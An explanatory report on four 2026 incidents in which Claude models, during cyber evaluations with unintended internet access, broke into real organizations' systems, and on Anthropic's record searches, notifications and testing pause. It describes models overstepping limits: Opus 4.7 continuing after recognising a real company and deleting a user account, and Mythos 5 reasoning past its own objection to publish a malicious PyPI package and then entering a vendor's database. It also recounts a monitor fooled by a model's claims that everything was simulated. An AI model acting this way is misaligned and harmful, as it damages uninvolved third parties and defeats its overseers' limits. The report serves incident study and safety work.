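# How Anthropic paused and rebuilt its cybersecurity testing after Claude broke into real systems in 2026

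## Background: the tests and the four intrusions

In the first seven months of 2026, four versions of Claude, the American company Anthropic's family of AI models, broke into real organizations' computer systems while taking tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had meant the tests to run without internet access and had told the models that they did, but setup errors left ways to reach it. The company found three of the intrusions in July and the fourth in August. It halted the tests, notified the organizations, and over the following weeks changed how it isolates and monitors such tests and what it asks of the outside companies that run them. In July it blamed mainly the setup, but by September it also faulted the models.

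On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23 for signs that Claude had also reached the internet.

Nearly everything known about the four cases comes from Anthropic's reading of those records. Anthropic described the first three on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On September 9 it published a much longer assessment, which added the fourth case and changed some details. Where the two accounts differ, this report follows the later one by default, because it rests on more analysis and Anthropic corrected it again the next day.

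### Why developers test hacking ability

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers run these tests on pre-release models, which are still in training or testing and not yet available to customers. They need the results before release to decide what protections the product should ship with. A model that can break into a company network unaided needs stricter controls than one that can't. Anthropic began running these tests in February 2025, when it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises. By the time of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most powerful models, it had added CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks that measure whether a model can find vulnerabilities nobody has reported.

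The tests in all four incidents were capture-the-flag challenges, like the exercises in Cybench. The format is common in human security training. An organizer hides a piece of data, the flag, on a target machine, and the player has to break in and retrieve it. When the player is an AI model, the developer gives it a fictional scenario and a computer to start from, but doesn't specify a method. For example, the model might play an employee attacking the internal network of an invented firm. The model then works alone. It writes its reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result, and repeats the process, often thousands of times. The record of the reasoning, actions and results is called the transcript.

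The tests should run inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Designers commonly make the sandbox realistic, because success against an obviously fake target is poor evidence of what a model could do to a real network. But Anthropic pointed out in July that when the fake targets look real, a target's realistic appearance gives a model no clear sign that it has left the exercise.

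Ordinary customers only get Claude with cyber safeguards, chiefly classifiers that screen the model's input and output in real time and block work such as writing malware. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers get versions with those safeguards reduced so that they can measure capability accurately. The safeguards would interfere because a capture-the-flag challenge is a request to hack something. When Anthropic later ran the classifiers of three released models over the transcripts of the first three incidents, every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), probably on the instructions for the exercise alone. With the safeguards on, the test would have ended before it measured anything. OpenAI gives a similar reason for switching off its own classifiers. It wants to estimate the most that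 a model can do, which is also what an attacker who got past the classifiers would have to work with.

The models in the Claude incidents kept their built-in safety training and ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. That lack of access protected only Anthropic. Anthropic conceded in August that it had largely relied on the sandbox to protect everyone else. A single layer is a weak defense in cyber evaluations because they favor persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times, so even a rare failure is likely to occur eventually.

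Anthropic gets some of its tests from evaluation partners, outside organizations that build or run tests for AI developers. These partners can offer a wider range of scenarios than one company could produce, and their assessments are independent of the developer. The arrangement also splits responsibility for the test environment between two organizations, which appears to have mattered here. Anthropic traced the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular. It wrote that neither company had known until July about the misconfiguration, a setup error that leaves open a path that should be closed. At the end of July, Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

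### Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026

The earliest intrusion was the last to become known. It involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a copy saved before training was complete. According to Anthropic, the intrusion began when the model mistakenly gave its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's. This knocked the target offline and made the challenge impossible to solve.

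The model recognized this and tried to abort the task with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its evaluation harness, the software that runs the test. The model tried to give up seven more times over the rest of the run.

Unable to quit, the model looked for other permitted ways to reach the target. When that failed, it started exploring. It found a route to the open internet, which a different model would also use months later, and came across a third party's machine. It used a password from a file on that machine to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier, and read personal information about one person connected with the third party. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

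In its written reasoning, the model treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise nearly throughout, and only once raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unrelated. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about the other three, in large part because the model repeatedly tried to abort. Anthropic has also studied this case the least and describes its assessment as preliminary. The ranking reflects the model's conduct rather than the effect on the machine's owner, since the model still gained administrator access.

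### Claude Opus 4.7: four runs against one company

Anthropic dates the earliest incidents in its July report to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models in that report, so its runs were probably among the earliest. Its task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of a particular user, which was the flag.

Irregular had given the fictional company a name nearly identical to a real company's. The coincidence would have been harmless in a sealed sandbox, but this environment had unintended direct internet access. In four separate runs, the model failed to get what it needed from the simulated target, searched more widely, and found the real company's live web application. OpenAI has reported the same kind of coincidence in one of Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models.

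Anthropic analyzed one of the four runs in most depth, the one with the most aggressive actions. There the model spent about 1,800 of its roughly 2,070 actions on the intended target before it found the real company. After that it moved quickly. Within about a hundred actions it had:

- downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users, whom it counted as 433;
- read user data and found secrets such as credentials;
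- deleted a user account and pulled users' chat histories.

The attack ended when the application's backend stopped responding and the model lost access. The July account left out the deletion, among other details, but described how the model extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Even without mentioning the deletion, Anthropic had called this incident's impact the most serious of the three it then knew about.

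In the company's user list, the model also found entries such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

### Claude Mythos 5: a malicious package on PyPI

Mythos 5's task was to hack another fictional company. Around its thirtieth action, out of almost 1,900, it used credentials it had found inside the exercise, which turned out to open a connection to the real internet. It also found a document with a made-up company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a certain package from PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. No package of that name existed.

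The model decided to publish a malicious package under the missing name. The fictional company's systems would presumably install it and expose their credentials. Anthropic finds it plausible that the challenge's designers intended this solution, but is not sure. The registry was the real PyPI, not a mock registry in a sealed sandbox, where the package would have hurt nobody.

Publishing to PyPI requires an account, which requires an email address. The model spent most of the session trying to get one. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and tried to find money to pay for the number, first with credentials for online payment processors and then with cryptocurrency. These attempts failed. It finally registered through a free email service and uploaded the package. Anthropic said in July that having to go to such lengths would probably have made a human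 player realize that this was no longer just an exercise. The model had considered this early on, when it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned away the concern.

Fifteen systems outside the test installed and ran the package. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them for malware. If so, no ordinary user was affected. One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials in the process. The model, which had no prior information about the vendor, used them to enter the vendor's live database.

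PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package in less than an hour, according to Anthropic's correction of September 10. Anthropic had earlier given the time as roughly an hour in July and about 90 minutes in the first version of the September post. The run continued after the removal, and the model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out. Nothing in the test's design helped limit the damage, which stayed small because of PyPI's defenses and who happened to install the package.

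The model's behavior in this incident worries Anthropic most, even though in July the company judged the harm to the chat company more serious. The incident is also the easiest for outsiders to check. Anthropic has published a transcript of the run, and people outside the company worked out which package the model uploaded. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, reports that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the open web correctly identified it as "mlflow-ui".

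### The internal research model

The fourth model, a general-purpose research model, has no public name. Anthropic did not intend it for general release and expects it to be about as capable as Mythos 5. In its written reasoning, the model refers to June 2026 as the current date, which suggests the run took place around then.

The model had to attack a set of targets that it could reach through a gateway. Those targets had live internet connections, so the model could reach the open internet by routing its traffic through them. For about 470 actions, it worked on the challenge as intended and did not do this. Then the environment shut down the target machine, which had a preset lifetime of 24 hours, and the model could no longer complete the task.

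While looking for the missing target, the model reached the public internet. Unlike the other models, it put considerable effort into testing whether what it saw was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. On that assumption, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It found live machines near its original target and took them for those of other players in the same competition, but they belonged to unrelated organizations. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one company's internet-facing application, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. Anthropic first wrote in its September post that the model had penetrated several systems, then corrected this to one the following day.

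Some time later the model noticed the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope, and stopped attacking it. This was the only one of the seven runs in the four incidents in which an attack ended because the model recognized what it was attacking. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging in July, but its later experiments suggest that the stop may have been luck.

### What the four tests had in common

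The same partner built all four tests. Anthropic named Irregular in connection with the first three, and its September post attributes the fourth to the same partner. In all four prompts, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false. None of the prompts stated the scope of the exercise (the permitted targets, actions and networks) or limited where the model could search for the flag.

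The false statement that there was no internet access described the environment but did not forbid anything, and the prompt stated no scope, so a model that found a working connection broke no rule by using it. The model could also conclude that whatever it reached was part of the exercise, since it had been told there was no internet. Anthropic later changed its view of how far this excuses the models. The excuse fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because that model knew it had reached a real company. In that case, the missing scope seems to have mattered more, because the model assumed that a reachable system with the right name was a permitted target. In July, Anthropic thought that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

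The models reached outside systems in different ways. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, the Opus 4.6 checkpoint and the research model went through other machines in the exercise, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found along the way. Correcting any single setting therefore probably would not have prevented all four intrusions. None of the Claude models had to defeat the sandbox, so these cases differ from a sandbox escape, in which a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems outside it, as OpenAI's models did. Axios corrected its story to make clear that, by Anthropic's account, the Claude models did not "escape".

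In three of the four incidents, the models went outside the test only after getting stuck on the intended task. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint had disabled its own target, the research model's target had been switched off on schedule, and Opus 4.7 had made no progress for most of its session. Mythos 5 was the exception and settled on its plan within about 70 actions. The runs were also long, with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, which gave a stuck model plenty of time to look beyond its intended target.

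In the three incidents Anthropic knew about in July, it found that Claude had relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had used no complex vulnerabilities. Each run involved a single copy of the model, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond capturing the flag. A further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, does not belong to this group because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

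Several fairly ordinary precautions might have prevented the intrusions or exposed them sooner. Anthropic listed checking every path to the internet before a test, watching the logs during it, and reading the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. It wrote that both companies had fallen short. The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months.

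## Searching the test records and notifying those affected

### The July search

The January intrusion stayed hidden for so long partly because Anthropic wasn't reviewing most of the transcripts. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but acknowledged in August that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests were over. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. In July, Anthropic found six intruding runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random tenth of those transcripts would have had a 53% chance of including none of the six.

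On Thursday, July 23, Anthropic set out to search every cyber evaluation run in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, looking for evidence that it had. That day, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have done so, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents.

No team of people could read that much in two days, when a single transcript can record 2,000 actions. Anthropic used what it calls an agentic search. The term generally means that an AI model gets a goal and search tools, then decides what to look up and which records to open. Anthropic said in September that it chose this method because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose quickly. Such a search is fast because the agent doesn't go through every record by a fixed procedure, but this also makes it hard to know afterwards what the agent skipped.

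In August, Anthropic found another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which the search had missed. It was assembling transcripts at the time for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and was preparing to review the incidents. Anthropic scanned the missed set and found the January intrusion by the Opus 4.6 checkpoint.

Anthropic hasn't said how large the set was or why the July search missed the January run. That run used a different challenge, but in the same partner-built environment as the other three incidents, so a list of every run in that environment should have included it. The mistake therefore seems to have been more in choosing which records to examine than in reading them.

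In July, Anthropic reported finding three incidents in 141,006 runs where Claude could have had internet access. The count was right for those runs, but when Anthropic published it, the company didn't know that other runs had also had internet access.

### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as in July. The new search covered all transcripts from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It also covered reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored tasks on which a model trains by trial and error, and the logs of subagents, to which a model delegates parts of a task.

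This time Anthropic worked in two stages. It first screened all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the transcripts that had been flagged. Such a design saves money because a simple filter can run over hundreds of millions of records, and the AI model, which is more expensive to run, reads only the ones the filter flags.

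The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, and the other 472 million or so did not go on to the second stage. From the flagged transcripts, the second stage picked out the four incidents already known, which comprised seven runs. Anthropic reported that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic knew about all four incidents before the large scan began, although some press coverage credited the scan with finding them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that finding them required the scan, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* gives much the same impression in its title. The scan found no further incidents, and how much that result is worth depends on how many real cases the two stages would miss.

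The first stage would miss a run that left no recognizable address in the transcript. For example, a model can start a script that contacts an outside server without printing the server's address, or reach the internet through another machine with an ordinary internal name. Anthropic hasn't published the filter's exact rule, but it must have been narrower than matching any web link. Links are common in code and documentation, so matching them all would probably have flagged far more than 1.9%.

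The second stage would miss a case if Claude judged the transcript harmless. This is a real risk, since Anthropic found that another Claude-based monitor mostly overlooked the Mythos 5 attack after reading the model's claims that everything was simulated. The large scan did pick out that incident, so its second stage evidently did not make the same mistake there.

Misses at the two stages compound. If each stage caught 90% of the real cases that reached it, the whole search would catch 81%. These percentages are illustrative, because Anthropic hasn't published a measured rate for either stage.

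The scan found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which is the best available check on whether it works. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scan that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four about one time in twenty. The check may also overstate the scan's reliability, because Anthropic knew what these four incidents looked like when it designed the scan.

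Even so, the result makes it unlikely that there were many more incidents of the same kind. The known intrusions were long and noisy, and a model that takes hundreds of actions on outside systems gives the filter many chances to detect an address. If ten more such cases existed and the search had only an even chance of catching each one, it would miss all ten about once in a thousand times. If only one or two existed, it could miss them much more easily. The calculation also assumes that the misses are independent, and the July search gives reason to doubt this, because a whole set of transcripts dropped out of it at once.

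There are also things the scan could not have found however well it worked:

- The scan covered many non-cyber evaluations, but not all of them. It also doesn't seem to have included tests that outsiders ran on their own systems. The UK AI Security Institute's case was public by then and didn't appear among the results.
- A transcript shows what the model did and what came back to it. It doesn't show everything that happened on the other side, such as what a malicious package did on a machine that never reported back. Network logs or the victim's own records would be needed for that.
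- Anthropic ruled out only cases at least as severe as the four. It hasn't said how many lesser ones it found or where it drew the line.

On August 31, Anthropic described a separate review of recent internal evaluations of pre-release models. Automated monitors found less serious cases in which models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. In the evaluations that ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the review found no model that had broken out of the sandbox to reach outside resources.

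### Notifying the organizations

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on Friday, July 24, and contacted Irregular and the three affected organizations on Monday, July 27. By July 30, when it published its account, it had reached two of the three organizations and was working with them on repairs. Neither had detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic wrote that it had "notified" all three that Monday but was still trying to reach one, so "notified" seems to mean that it had sent a message. On September 9 it wrote that it had notified all affected parties, including the owner of the machine from the January incident. It hasn't said whether or when the third organization answered.

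Three days was quick compared with the pace of the preceding months, but the owner of a compromised system would presumably have wanted to know on the Friday. Anthropic had stopped its own cyber evaluations on the Thursday, but it did not warn Irregular, which may have been running similar environments for other developers, until the following week.

The delay between each intrusion and its notice is harder to work out because Anthropic has published at most the month, not the day. The ranges below give the shortest and longest delays that the known dates allow.

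| Model | Intrusion | Notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 checkpoint | January 2026 | between August 1 and September 9 | 182 to 251 days |
| Opus 4.7 | probably April | July 27 | 88 to 117 days |
| Internal research model | probably June | July 27 | 27 to 56 days |
| Mythos 5 | between April and July 23 | July 27 | 4 to 117 days |

Anthropic couldn't reach one of the three organizations at first, and the true delay for that organization was at least three days longer than the table shows. Anthropic hasn't said which organization it was.

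These delays may have left one system's owner exposed for six months or more after the Opus 4.6 checkpoint changed the system's settings to make access easier and collected credentials. The research model installed a remote-control script on a company's application. Unless the owners happened to change their passwords or rebuild their machines in the meantime, anyone else who found these openings could have used them.

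Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything, which is another reason not to rely on victims to raise the alarm. The three were a chat company that had lost a user account, a security vendor whose business is detecting malware, and the company whose application the research model entered. So at least one of the two that had noticed nothing was the chat company or the security vendor.

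Anthropic also notified the team behind PyPI and gave it indicators, the technical traces that others can use to recognize an attack. The package was already gone by then. Fifteen systems ran the package, but in July Anthropic counted only one of their owners, the vendor whose database the model entered, among the three affected organizations. The other systems had also run malicious code, though warning their owners was less urgent if the systems were all malware scanners, as Anthropic believes. Anthropic hasn't said whether its statement about notifying all affected parties includes these owners.

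### Withheld names

Anthropic named neither the victims nor the package. Withholding names is normal practice and protects victims from further attacks and embarrassment, but here it led some people to suspect other companies. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes how several people asked StepSecurity, a company that analyzes packages for malware, whether it was the vendor in Anthropic's account. The description fitted many companies in the business. StepSecurity had received no notice but didn't want to treat that as proof, so it asked Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not one of the three organizations and had not missed any message. The post is on StepSecurity's own blog and also advertises its products, but the exchange shows that a company in doubt could get an answer within a day or so of the disclosure.

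The missing package name caused a different problem, because anyone checking whether a machine once installed a malicious package needs to know its name. Outsiders guessed, and Corgea (2026), a security company's account, connected the incident with a package called "anthropickit", apparently wrongly. According to Hakan, the member of the online group who correctly identified "mlflow-ui" told the others on September 6 that the write-up was about a month old. If so, a determined outsider could have found the right name by early August. Withholding it did little to keep the incident anonymous, and defenders who relied on the wrong guess would have searched their machines for the wrong package.

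### What Anthropic published, and its corrections

Anthropic published the first account of the incidents on July 30, six days after identifying them and three days after contacting the organizations. It promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run within a week. In July it also said that it couldn't publish the other transcripts for the time being, to protect the organizations affected. It announced the release of the PyPI transcript on September 9, about five weeks after the deadline. The public can read that one run, and METR has access to all seven under its agreement.

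Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August, but its post of August 31 still referred to three incidents. The fourth incident first appeared in the assessment of September 9. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the delay, such as needing time to confirm the case or wanting to tell the machine's owner first, but it hasn't given one.

Anthropic has corrected its accounts several times. On August 3 it fixed the name of the evaluation in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a detail with no bearing on Claude. On September 10 it made two more substantial corrections, to how long the package was on PyPI and how many systems the research model entered. Both made the events look less serious. Anthropic labeled these changes as corrections and dated them.

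Anthropic made other revisions in new text without correcting the old text, and most of them made the events look worse. The count rose from three incidents to four and from six runs to seven, and the earliest date moved from April back to January. Readers learned in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted a user account and that Mythos 5 had published three versions of its malicious package. Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation of what the models had believed. None of this suggests that Anthropic was hiding things in July, when it had spent less than a week on the material and warned that details might change. But the July post has only one dated correction, at the bottom, so someone who read only that post would get an account that Anthropic no longer holds.

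### Legal duties

Anthropic did not cite a legal duty in any of these posts as its reason for notifying anyone, nor did it mention telling a regulator or a police force. Three kinds of law are relevant, but whether they required more depends on facts that are not public, especially who the organizations are and where their users live.

Breach-notification laws mostly apply to the organization that holds the personal data, not whoever took it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization that controls personal data must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. California requires businesses to tell residents when an unauthorized person acquires their unencrypted personal information. Its definition of personal information is narrower and includes an email address only when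 combined with a password or security answer that opens the account. The chat company's list of email addresses would count as personal data in Europe, but in California the list alone probably wouldn't require a notice. The credentials and chat histories that Opus 4.7 also obtained could change that, depending on what was in them.

In either place, such deadlines generally start when the organization discovers the breach. A company that hadn't noticed the breach couldn't report it, so its users' chance of hearing about it depended on Anthropic notifying the company. Each week that Anthropic didn't search its records delayed the news for those users as well.

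Computer-misuse law does not fit these events well. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Claude is not a legal person, so a criminal case would depend on what people at Anthropic or Irregular intended, and by Anthropic's account nobody at either company knew that the tests had internet access. If that is right, the case looks weak. It would look stronger if someone had known of the open connection and let the tests continue, which is one reason it matters that Anthropic stopped them on the day it found the first signs.

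A civil claim for negligence wouldn't require intent. The dispute would be over whether Anthropic and Irregular took reasonable care, and Anthropic's own list of precautions the two companies could have taken would help a claimant. The claimant would still have to show a loss that the law compensates. How the companies would divide any damages may depend on their contract, which isn't public.

The third law was written for AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term sounds as if it would cover a model that breaks into companies, but the definition is narrow. It covers four situations:

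- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

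On the published facts, none of the four intrusions seems to qualify. Nobody is known to have been hurt, the damage was far below the threshold, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did. That last finding rests on Anthropic's reading of its own transcripts, which largely determines whether the fourth situation applies. The act also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so Anthropic could have filed one without the public learning of it.

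The US Federal Trade Commission has since subpoenaed Anthropic for information in a consumer-protection inquiry, but the subpoena is not a finding that the company broke a duty.

### Credit for disclosure, and the late start

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing if no law compelled it to. Two of the victims had noticed nothing, and there is no sign that the third had. The January case would have been especially easy to keep quiet because it involved an unfinished version of an older model and came to light after the news coverage had died down. Anthropic also urged other developers to search their own records. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, noted that Anthropic had found the activity by reading its own transcripts. But he drew the same lesson from its case as from OpenAI's, that the outcome still depends on the basics of containment.

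The weak point is that Anthropic began the search only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, greeted the news with "It happened again!" and observed that OpenAI's incident had inspired Anthropic to double-check its logs. Anthropic said in its post that it had begun the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, but it also called the review "proactive" when it listed the differences from OpenAI's case. Both descriptions are accurate in their way, because no victim had complained before the search began.

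The late start is harder to excuse because the search was so quick. Anthropic started two days after OpenAI's post and found its three incidents a day later, so neither cost nor difficulty can have been much of an obstacle. The evidence in the Opus 4.7 transcripts was also clear, since the model had written in its reasoning that it was on a real website. If Anthropic had run the same search in early May, it would probably have found those runs, closed the internet connection, and prevented the research model's intrusion in June.

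In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its own systems, and it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort focused mainly on protecting Anthropic from attackers and from its own agents. Anthropic wrote in August that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run with third parties.

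## The pause in cyber evaluations and training

In July, besides searching its records and notifying the victims, Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations. Over the following weeks it also suspended part of the training of its unreleased models. By August 31 it had restarted most of this work. The stoppages covered different activities, lasted different lengths of time and had different conditions for restarting, though press reports often described them as a single pause.

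### What stopped, and for how long

Anthropic wrote in July that it had stopped all cyber evaluations on July 23, the first day of its search. It stopped them on suspicion, a day before it identified the three intrusions.

On August 31, Anthropic described the pause more narrowly, saying it had paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and "briefly paused internal ones as well". The two accounts are compatible if everything stopped on July 23 and Anthropic's own tests resumed before those involving outside partners. Taken literally, "all" would also include tests of models already on sale, which Anthropic didn't mention in August.

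The start of the external pause is less clear. Anthropic didn't tell Irregular about the intrusions until July 27. Anthropic may have stopped its partners' tests on July 23 without explaining why, or "all" may have meant only the tests that Anthropic ran itself. Either way, external testing had resumed by August 31, so the external pause lasted 39 days at most. Reuters put its length at roughly a month, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026).

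| What stopped | Start | Status on August 31 | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | July 23 | running again after a "brief" pause | a classifier that blocks escape attempts, a review of recent transcripts, stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes |
| External cyber evaluations of pre-release models | July 23 or soon after | running again | partners follow a new set of practices |
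| Higher-risk RL environments for pre-release models | not published | partly running again after "several weeks" | a version of the classifier adapted to training |
| The RL environments still closed | not published | paused | manual review or a newer classifier |

Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning (RL) as well as the tests in which the intrusions had happened. RL can carry a similar risk because a model in training may also run commands in a sandbox, and a wrong network setting could let it out. Anthropic said the training pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Axios). It had to do extra work on the monitoring before using it in training, where a model might learn to evade it.

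Anthropic wrote on August 31 that "the majority of RL has resumed". It didn't say what share had stopped, so outsiders can't tell how much the pause slowed training. It also hasn't announced when the last environments reopened.

Anthropic called the measures behind the restart preliminary. When it resumed its internal tests, it was still fixing sandbox misconfigurations found in its transcript review, and still using pre-release models to look for flaws in the software that isolates the sandboxes. It relied on better containment and monitoring to restart before it had finished investigating why the models had behaved as they did.

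### Conflicting press accounts

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported on July 31 that Anthropic had halted all cybersecurity evaluations, which matches Anthropic's own post. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) describes a smaller halt, limited to evaluations that could reach the public internet, but Anthropic's wording is the better guide to the halt's scope. The Xinhua article also reports that Anthropic found no evidence of theft or exposure of sensitive information, which contradicts Anthropic's account of the attack on the chat company.

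There was similar confusion about the restart. Anthropic had already lifted the pause on external evaluations when Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) reported that the company hadn't specified when it would do so. The post announces the restart well after the paragraph about the pause, in a part about rules for partners, where it is easy to miss.

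Anthropic reported pausing only the higher-risk RL environments. It reported no halt that summer to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Nolan (2026) therefore described the pause too broadly in the Fortune article *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writing that the company had paused "training of unreleased models" for several weeks.

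Anthropic had also paused other work in the spring, before anyone there knew of the intrusions. Those measures therefore weren't part of the response, though some coverage listed them alongside the later pauses. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, and its product teams stopped developing most new features while engineers worked on security. Each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

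### The cost of stopping safety tests

Pausing a safety test also creates a safety risk. Without new results to guide its choice of safeguards, a developer can delay the release, rely on older evidence, or use safeguards that may be stricter than necessary. If training continues during the pause, the model may also get better at hacking while nobody is measuring that ability. The RL pause would have reduced this last problem, but only for the environments it covered.

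An early indication of how much testing Anthropic had lost came on September 1, the day after it announced the restart. It released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is for vetted users. A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its test results for a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this pair gives results from four tests of hacking ability, all with the safeguards off:

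- In ExploitBench, the model received 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and had to turn each into a working attack. It fully succeeded in 222 of 410 runs.
- In OSS-Fuzz, it had to find a flaw in open-source software without hints and develop an attack from it. It reached the top score on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.
- In the Firefox 147 test, it produced working attacks in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.
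- ExploitGym contains 869 known vulnerabilities in browsers, operating systems and other software. Mythos 5.1 again did better than Mythos 5.

If Anthropic ran every test in full, it did at least 2,300 runs. The company says it normally tests the final version of a model, so many of these runs probably happened in August, after the internal pause had ended. This fits Anthropic's description of that pause as brief and suggests that the company lost little in-house testing.

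The new isolation disrupted one of Anthropic's tests, in which an automated attacker tries to get a safeguarded model to help with hacking. Two of the tasks no longer worked in the new sandbox, so Anthropic removed them and added seven others. Because scores from the old and new versions wouldn't have been comparable, Anthropic ran the new version on three earlier models as well as on Fable 5.1.

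The loss may have been greater for tests built by partners. None of the four capability tests in the system card is a long exercise in which the model attacks a simulated company's network, the kind of exercise involved in the intrusions. Such exercises matter for Anthropic's risk tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself, develop new methods and adapt when it meets resistance. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but wrote that it was getting closer to Tier 2.

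A network exercise seems more relevant to that boundary than a test of whether the model can exploit one program. The Firefox test has also become less informative, because a model that succeeds in 98% of trials has almost no room to improve on it. Still, Anthropic didn't say the pause caused the absence of partner-built exercises, and it may have had results it chose not to publish.

Outside companies tested Fable 5.1's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get past them, 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, and Gray Swan used an automated attacker. These tests help judge what the public could do with the released model, but they don't measure what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

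When a developer is unsure about a model, it may block some of its customers' harmless requests to be safe. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. It cited the model's stronger hacking ability as the reason, not the pause, but missing test results would also give a developer reason to block more.

Anthropic hasn't published how much money the summer pauses cost or how much work they delayed, and it hasn't linked any late release to them. This makes it hard to judge how much the pauses slowed the company down.

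### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for the most serious risks from its models. From 2023, it committed the company to stop training or deploying more powerful models if its safeguards weren't adequate for them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The old policy might not have required a pause in July anyway, because its triggers concerned abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the intrusions were far less serious. But after February, a decision to stop depended even more on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders.

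The usual objection to a unilateral pause is that competitors carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on the day Anthropic disclosed the intrusions, describes a growing view among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow but that no single company can risk going first. In a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support a way of slowing development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the letter.

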